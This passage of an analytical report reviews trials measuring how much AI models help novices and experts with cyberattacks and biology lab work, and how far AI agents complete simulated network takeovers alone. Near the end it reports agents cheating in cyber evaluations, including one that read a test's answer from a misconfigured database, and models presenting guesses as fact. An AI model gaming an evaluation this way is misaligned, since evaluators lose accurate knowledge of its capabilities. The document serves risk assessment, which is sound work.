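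AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither the differences in speed nor most of the differences in completing whole chains were statistically significant.

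The models refused at least one request from half the people with AI, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, which may be smaller than the uplift from the same models without them.

### What an insignificant result means

A result is statistically insignificant if chance alone could plausibly have produced it. AI may still have had an effect, which a trial of this size could miss. Suppose that half of the 157 participants were novices, so that about 39 had AI and 39 did not, and that 30% of novices finished the easiest chain without AI. A rise of 18 percentage points, to 48%, would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. At the top of that range, AI would more than double the share of novices who finish. A trial would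 need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point effect.

The evidence that novices gain more than technical participants is weaker still. The two gains differ by 13 points, but on similar assumptions the margin of error for that difference is about 29 points, because both gains are uncertain. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe their evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited.

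If none of 39 people finishes one of the harder chains, the true success rate among such people could still be as high as 7%. A trial of this size could therefore miss a rise from 0.1% to 5%, which among 10,000 novices would mean 500 successful attackers instead of ten. The trial does rule out a very large effect, because if chatbots had let half of the novices finish the harder chains, about 20 of the 39 would have done so.

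The same gain in percentage points can also mean different increases in the number of successful attackers. An 18-point rise from 50% to 68% means about a third more successful attackers, while one from 5% to 23% means more than four times as many. Estimating harm with the formula of Murray and colleagues requires the ratio of the success rates rather than the difference between them.

### Getting started and carrying on

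The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would have improved performance throughout the chain.

If they are right, novices are limited partly by the difficulty of getting started. A person who doesn't know what to look at first may give up before reaching a stage that is too hard for them. This explains why Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer, as well as to fix known flaws. Collier and Clayton found a similar effect in criminal markets, where a small inconvenience was enough to put customers off.

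AI's help with getting started could also explain why it helped on the easiest chain and made no visible difference on the others. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of getting past the first questions, from 30% to 60%, but doesn't help after that. On an easy chain, where novices who get that far have a 60% chance of finishing, overall success rises from 18% to 36%. On a hard chain, where they have only a 2% chance of finishing, it rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. Success doubles in both cases, but a trial with a few dozen novices could detect only the first increase. The first questions are an obstacle on both chains, but on the hard chain the later stages still limit novices.

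A simple comparison of results on the later questions could understate execution uplift for two reasons. If those questions were also harder, nearly everyone may have failed them, which would hide any effect of AI. And if AI gets weaker novices past the first questions, the people who reach the later ones with AI will be less skilled on average than those who reach them without it.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from skill and how much from motivation. A criminal who expects to be paid has more reason to persist than a volunteer in a study, so a chatbot's encouragement may matter less to the criminal. Someone who has never tried hacking may respond more like the volunteers.

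A case study of one beginner supports the idea of onboarding uplift. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on competition challenges over almost a year. They concluded that the agent made it easier to start by providing an overview, structure and guidance. But the student co-wrote the paper and had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems, so this is weak evidence about ordinary beginners.

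### How beginners used the AI

The RAND trial compares people with and without AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about how people use a model. The researchers gave 41 participants in a 24-hour student competition an assistant with access to Anthropic's models, and analysed 2,299 chat messages. The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

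Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but participants most often pasted in a whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed a sample of the chats and thought these users were acting as little more than a link between the assistant and the computer.

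Expert players added information the model lacked, such as an error message or a suspicion about why a server was responding slowly. Beginners who had given it too little context often kept pursuing an approach that could not work. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the model the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked even less often than novices' other methods.

Experience with AI appeared to make up for some missing hacking knowledge. Of the people who knew little about hacking but had experience with AI, 64% reached a middling or high score. Of those with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. The people they counted as experienced may therefore have done well partly because they had practised hacking or were already good at it.

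The researchers also ran agents that used the same models on the same 17 challenges. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, for less than $100. So the models could do more than most teams got them to do, and many players were limited by their own ability to direct the AI. The same is probably true of the RAND trial, since Sperisen and colleagues later found that agents could solve each of its challenges in under an hour.

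Some beginners did use the model to learn. One kept asking for explanations, applied them to the next task, and finished second among the complete beginners. This may not be typical. CyLab Academy (2026) analysed student competition results from 2021 to 2026 and found that newcomers now arrive better prepared, but that returning students have improved at nearly half the earlier rate since AI tools became widely available. These data don't come from an experiment, but they fit the idea that AI raises what a beginner can do straight away more than it builds lasting skill.

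Novices gained much more in a test of a narrower skill, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It helps attackers find flaws. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, with AI available for one of them, chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the level of the experts. The experts gained little, and the AI sometimes misled them about where the flaws were.

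This is a large effect, but the "novices" included students who had taken courses such as malware analysis, and the researchers recruited mainly people who had already used AI for this work. They also measured only how well people understood a program, which is one part of attacking it. The study suggests that AI can close a gap at one step for people who already know roughly what the step involves. Complete beginners might benefit less.

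### The Hack The Box competitions

The evidence that experts gain the most from AI comes from Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions and sells cybersecurity training. Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not use AI.

The solve rate in the table is the share of teams that solved a challenge. Speed is based on the median time those teams took to solve it.

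| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

As team performance rose, the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank and their advantage in speed grew. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The company's claim that AI gave elite teams up to 4.1 times the output restates their speed. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

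Teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison isn't a randomised trial. Teams that bring an agent may be more skilled or better prepared than the others, and some brought specialised products. One agent that Tang and colleagues tested was a proprietary security assistant that had been among the top performers at NeuroGrid.

In Hack The Box's larger 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had agent accounts, but only 33 of the top 100 did. The company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the better results. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, points out that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help.

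The tiers are also a problem because Hack The Box ranked teams by their results, which already include any help from AI. A group of beginners with an excellent agent would count as an elite team. Faster teams also have time to solve more challenges and so tend to rank higher, which makes it less surprising that the top AI teams were fast. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the elite AI tier contains only six teams.

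Even the size of the overall advantage depends on how it is calculated. Among teams that attempted a challenge, 73% of those with AI and 46% of those without solved at least one, a ratio of 1.6. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the others 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The company got 3.2 by calculating a ratio for each challenge and averaging the ratios. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve an easy challenge, and 4% and 1% solve a hard one. The average of the two ratios is 2.6, although the AI teams solved only 1.25 times as many challenges per team. A few challenges that hardly anyone solves can therefore raise the average considerably.

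Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its main conclusion, that companies should train their staff to direct AI. The company chose which figures to emphasise, though its interest doesn't make them wrong.

### Who gains more

Much of the apparent conflict between RAND and Hack The Box disappears when completion and speed are considered separately. Both found a larger advantage in completion for less skilled participants. RAND's novices gained 18 points, compared with 5 for its technical participants, and Hack The Box's ratio fell from 3.2 for all teams to 1.69 for the top 5%. Some of that fall is unavoidable because strong teams have less room to improve.

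Task difficulty explains much of the rest. Suppose AI gives everyone exactly the same help, multiplying their odds of success by four. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The effect on three people, or on one person at three levels of difficulty, would be:

| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 3.9 |
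| 20% | 50% | 30 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.1 |

The person in the middle gains the most percentage points, although the weakest person has the largest relative gain. RAND's results look much like the points column if novices on the easiest chain are in the middle row, technical participants on that chain are near the bottom, and almost everyone on the harder chains is at the top. AI could have produced this pattern even if it helped novices and technical participants equally.

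In the Hack The Box data, the size of AI's advantage also depends on whether it is measured as a gap or a ratio. On "very easy" challenges, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human teams succeeded, a gap of 23.5 percentage points. On "easy" ones, 20.1% and 5.9% did, which is a smaller gap of 14.2 points but a larger ratio. The company reports that AI's advantage peaked at 3.89 times on medium challenges and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Because that peak is in the ratio, it doesn't show that AI helped the most additional teams succeed at medium difficulty.

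The two sources do disagree on speed. RAND's novices sped up more than its technical participants, while Hack The Box found the largest gain among elite teams and a loss among some weak ones. RAND's difference may be due to chance, and both sources timed only those who succeeded. For example, one team might solve a challenge in two hours without AI while another never solves it. If the first still takes two hours with AI and the second now takes six, the median time among successful teams rises from two hours to four, although neither team became slower and one more succeeded. Weak teams with AI may look slow partly for this reason, though the loops that Hack The Box describes are also a plausible cause, since Tang and colleagues saw beginners get stuck in the same way.

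The trials also used different tools. RAND's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, which limits how much time even an expert can save. The agents at NeuroGrid could do the work directly, so a user who noticed their mistakes could save far more time. Such agents would let an experienced criminal group carry out more attacks with the same staff, and would mainly help a novice complete simple attacks that were previously too hard. The speed of elite competition teams is weaker evidence about state attackers, because a competition challenge doesn't require spending months learning how a particular power grid works.

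## Trials of people attempting biology tasks with AI

In two studies from February 2026, novices attempted biology tasks with AI models. The models helped a great deal on written and computer tasks, but made no difference to how many people finished the work in a physical laboratory.

Earlier trials mostly tested planning. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams with a language model wrote plans for a biological attack that were no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. The models used are long out of date, and a written plan doesn't show whether the team could carry it out.

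### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. Participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

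The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. Nobody told them how to do the work, but they could try as often as they liked.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

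AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. This gap just misses statistical significance, but it is significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them and a lower one at the last step of assembling DNA. A larger share of the AI group also started each task, which resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's cyber trial.

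The limiting stages for these novices were assembling DNA and producing the virus, and AI made no clear difference to either. More than half managed to grow cells without AI. By the product rule, if AI raised the chance of success at growing cells by a quarter and changed nothing else, completion of the core tasks would rise from 6.6% to 8.2%, or about one more person in a group of 77.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for the core sequence is 1.3, although the AI group completed it slightly less often. The model assumes that AI has a similar effect across tasks, so better results on the other tasks raise the estimate for the core sequence. This assumption is reasonable when data are scarce, but it could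 obscure a difference between tasks if AI helps with the easy ones and not with the hard ones.

### Written and computer tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity ("in silico" means on a computer). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and ordinary internet search. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, and the researchers randomly chose which of them had AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

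AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight question sets. They also beat human experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison favors the novices if they spent longer.

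The exception was a long virology problem, on which people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the most important scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this left participants mainly reading instead of searching for information. If so, part of AI's advantage on the other problems came from finding the right source, and AI would help an attacker less if they already had that source. The result is uncertain, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

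The written results come from only ten people. Each worked both with and without AI, which removes differences between individuals from the comparison but doesn't make the group representative of novices. Some participants in the study also had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack.

### Planning and hands-on work

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, considers the two studies together and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A finding in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is consistent with this. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for a virology experiment. It scored the plans on a ten-point scale and checked the scores by trying out selected plans in a laboratory.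 The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for those with only the internet. The institute did not publish the percentages behind this ratio.

The table puts the results on the same scale. The odds for the laboratory trial are calculated from the number of people who succeeded, and their ranges are approximate.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds multiplied by | 95% range |
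|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| Laboratory: growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Written and computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | just over 17% | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
| Writing a laboratory plan (UK AI Security Institute) | not published | not published | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |

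AI has larger effects on written tasks than in the laboratory, though the ranges overlap a little. There is good reason to expect this difference, because a model can supply the whole answer to a written question, while in a laboratory the user has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, judge the advice and carry it out. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, compares biology tests with memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well somebody will drive.

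Whether AI helped in the laboratory didn't depend simply on whether a task required knowledge or manual skill. Most of the novices managed to grow cells without a teacher, and AI seemed to help, even though the task calls for the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people learn from each other. AI didn't help people finish assembling DNA, which required a good deal of analysis before any handwork. The models often got this analysis wrong. People with AI requested their materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

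Zhang and colleagues found their largest gain on a computer task that also involved designing DNA, where average scores were 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The two tasks differed, and the participants in this one could program, which may have helped them get usable answers from a model. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the laboratory failures were failures of planning, which better models could prevent even if people's manual skills did not improve.

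The laboratory trial also left out several stages of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and let participants work on the tasks separately rather than as one project. Passing every task would therefore not have shown that a novice could set up a laboratory, acquire dangerous material, or prepare and release a weapon.

### Too few people finished

Only nine people in the whole laboratory trial completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups is very imprecise. The data are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

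Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was also too high, at 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

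So the trial is good evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but it does little to rule out a modest one. People had also disagreed about how often novices complete this work without AI, and the trial showed a lower rate than most forecasters expected.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was more favourable to AI but even less precise. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, a result at least as favourable to AI would occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped people who got stuck, and the paper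 gives inconsistent figures for how many of the internet group succeeded within two attempts.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these trials should concentrate on how AI helps instead of trying to reach statistical significance. They are right that cost matters, because it will usually keep laboratory trials small. Watching people closely can also reveal problems that a success rate doesn't show. In an early version of the trial, volunteers repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. But such observations can't show how many more people would succeed with AI, which we need to know to estimate risk.

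### How participants used the models

The weak result in the laboratory could be partly because people used the models poorly. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture of an experiment may help a model identify what went wrong. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group came to think that AI was helping them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

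Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how an experienced person handles equipment, which is hard to put into text. The comparison is a little unfair to AI because people could choose between several models, which may have split their ratings.

Hong and colleagues did not find that participants who used AI more were more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Heavier users would be expected to do better if the problem were that participants used AI too little. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Both results are little evidence about cause, because people may ask many questions either when they are stuck or when they have got far enough to need more answers. The institute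 has also not published how many people took part or how they compared with a group without AI.

The study by Zhang and colleagues provides better evidence that novices use models poorly, because models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49, novices with AI 0.25 and human experts 0.33. The novices must have failed to ask for good answers or rejected some they got. Novices with AI did beat the models on the broadest test, but its questions had been posted online and a few participants had found them.

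In the cyber competition that Tang and colleagues studied, agents working alone also did better than most teams using AI, so a criminal can let the agent carry out the attack. In the laboratory, the user still has to handle the materials, so better advice only helps if they can act on it. A user who accepted everything a model suggested would have done well on many of Zhang and colleagues' questions, but badly at the stage of the laboratory trial where the models recommended the wrong materials.

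Safeguards made little difference in either February study. Hong and colleagues used models without filters, and about 90% of those who had AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, so that figure may overstate how many got past them easily.

### What newer models might change

Both February studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, so the age of the models doesn't explain why their results differ, but both studies may now understate what AI can do. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts four major model launches during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. At that pace, developers will have replaced the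 models tested in any laboratory trial by the time its results are available.

After learning the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These figures could be too high or too low, because these forecasters were too optimistic about AI the first time, but forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on written tests.

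The median forecaster also estimated that if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, including accidents, would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double the estimated risk, presumably because forecasters thought most of the risk depends on other things, such as who wants to cause an outbreak.

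The newest evidence comes from developers, who test how well people can plan with a model before releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a biological trial with human participants only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gains in this trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

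### Trained scientists

Attackers with scientific training, like some members of Aum Shinrikyo, may get more out of AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

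| Group | Number of people | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But people with Opus 4.6 made more errors than those with Opus 4.5, which shows how noisy results from such small groups are. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the other two AI groups had three.

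Even the best plan still had two critical errors, so cutting the average from 6.6 errors to 4.3 would not make any more attempts succeed if everyone followed their plan exactly. A plan with two errors could still be useful to a team of specialists, who might notice and correct them during the work, but it would be nearly worthless to a beginner, who would probably carry on. Anthropic adds that there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult for experts too.

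In a second trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and largely due to the model's help. The model's answers often added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without any warning that it would fail. In separate tests, experts working with the model produced largely feasible scenarios, so the result still seems to have depended on the experts' own knowledge.

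A later trial suggests that AI can close much of the gap between specialist and non-specialist biologists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two specialised in plant disease and three did not. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

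The exercise had only five teams, and all of them used AI, so it can't show how much of the result was due to the model. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. All five biologists also already had scientific training. The exercise is therefore evidence that AI can help a scientist work in a neighbouring field, as the head of Aum's biological programme needed to do, but not that it can replace scientific training.

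According to the same system card, expertise still gave users an advantage. Models made errors of scale and presented guesses as established figures. Users who knew how to challenge the advice tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. In separate tests, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of two out of four for usefulness, indicating that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in fields close to their own. Of three chemistry experts, two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and the third found it no better than a textbook.

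Anthropic's overall judgements have become less reassuring. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Partly as a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. Anthropic chooses which tests to run and what to publish, so its findings need outside checks, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger.

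None of these tests of trained scientists went beyond plans and ratings. METR's post, written by a co-author of the laboratory trial, calls for work to begin on trials with expert teams. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision because the results could be dangerous.

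## Tests of AI agents carrying out attacks alone

People in the RAND cyber trial had to carry out the AI's advice themselves, so their skill limited what they could do with it. An agent runs the commands itself, reads the results and decides what to try next. If it can complete a stage alone, the user's skill at that stage stops mattering, so a novice may do about as well as an expert who gives it the same instructions.

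RAND later gave the same challenges to agents. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models that were publicly available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, including the two harder attack chains that almost nobody in the human trial had finished in eight hours. Each challenge took the agents less than an hour, and the full set cost less than $20.

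The researchers ran the agents themselves, using simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence, because no novices took part. A beginner, unlike a researcher, might give up because they don't know that each challenge has a solution, or might mistake a working attack for a frozen program and interrupt it.

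The models were also newer than those in the human trial, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using agents. But letting the AI do the work probably helped in itself, as it did in the student competition that Tang and colleagues studied.

In one case, a model built on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. This slightly inflates the result, but real intruders could benefit in the same way if a company only partly cleans up after a break-in.

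### A 32-step attack on a company network

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, at the start of 2026, AI still could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, they described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

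The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure how well AI agents carry out attacks alone. The range simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. A full takeover has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

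| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first full takeover by any model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to succeed, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so these early figures are too imprecise to establish which of the two models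 was better.

Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never finished, which fits the product rule. Under this rule, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a 96% chance of success at each one to finish 30% of the time, and just over 98% to finish 60% of the time.

The steps were probably not equally hard, though. Mythos Preview completed three runs and averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18 steps. If every step had been equally hard, they would have averaged about 12. The later steps may have been harder, or some runs may have used up their tokens.

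It is harder to say which stage limits an agent. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. If planning is the problem, no single stage is the limit, and a model that got better at long tasks could improve at every later stage.

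AISI also built Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones built in a route to full control, which a real company would leave open only by mistake. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

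Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least 74% on this network. However, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

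Mistakes in a test environment can make agents look more capable than they are. In a set of web-hacking tests described by SC Media, an agent got into a badly configured database that belonged to the test environment and found the answer there. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Zero Energy's setup error weakens the result somewhat, because an error that testers introduced doesn't show that an agent would find a comparable one at a real company. It doesn't invalidate the result, since real networks also contain mistakes and a criminal wouldn't care whether a route was intended.

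### How quickly agents are improving

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks that cover separate skills, such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

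AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, eight months from November 2025 and 4.7 months from February 2026. The time horizon would grow almost threefold per year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, tested ten security professionals for a separate study and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

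Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either AISI trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview appeared only a little over six months later. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at hacking, which explains part of the jump.

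These estimates are least reliable for long tasks, because AISI has only six and has timed few people on them. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates their ability. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and its average was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. These results come from a joint British and American assessment published by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

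### What whole attacks mean for novices

An AI agent's ability to complete a whole attack chain matters most for novices, because they were least able to manage the stages inside the network. In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would give novices no help with lateral movement over the following two years. Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones about three months after that period ended, so the forecast may have been right for the years it covered, but it is a poor guide to what novices can do now.

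In the earlier example with three invented attackers, the novice had a 40% chance of gaining entry and a 1% chance of succeeding overall. If an agent handles everything after entry and succeeds 60% of the time, as the newer Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, the novice's overall chance rises to 24%, and entry becomes the limiting stage. Buying a login that works 80% of the time would then raise the overall chance to 48%.

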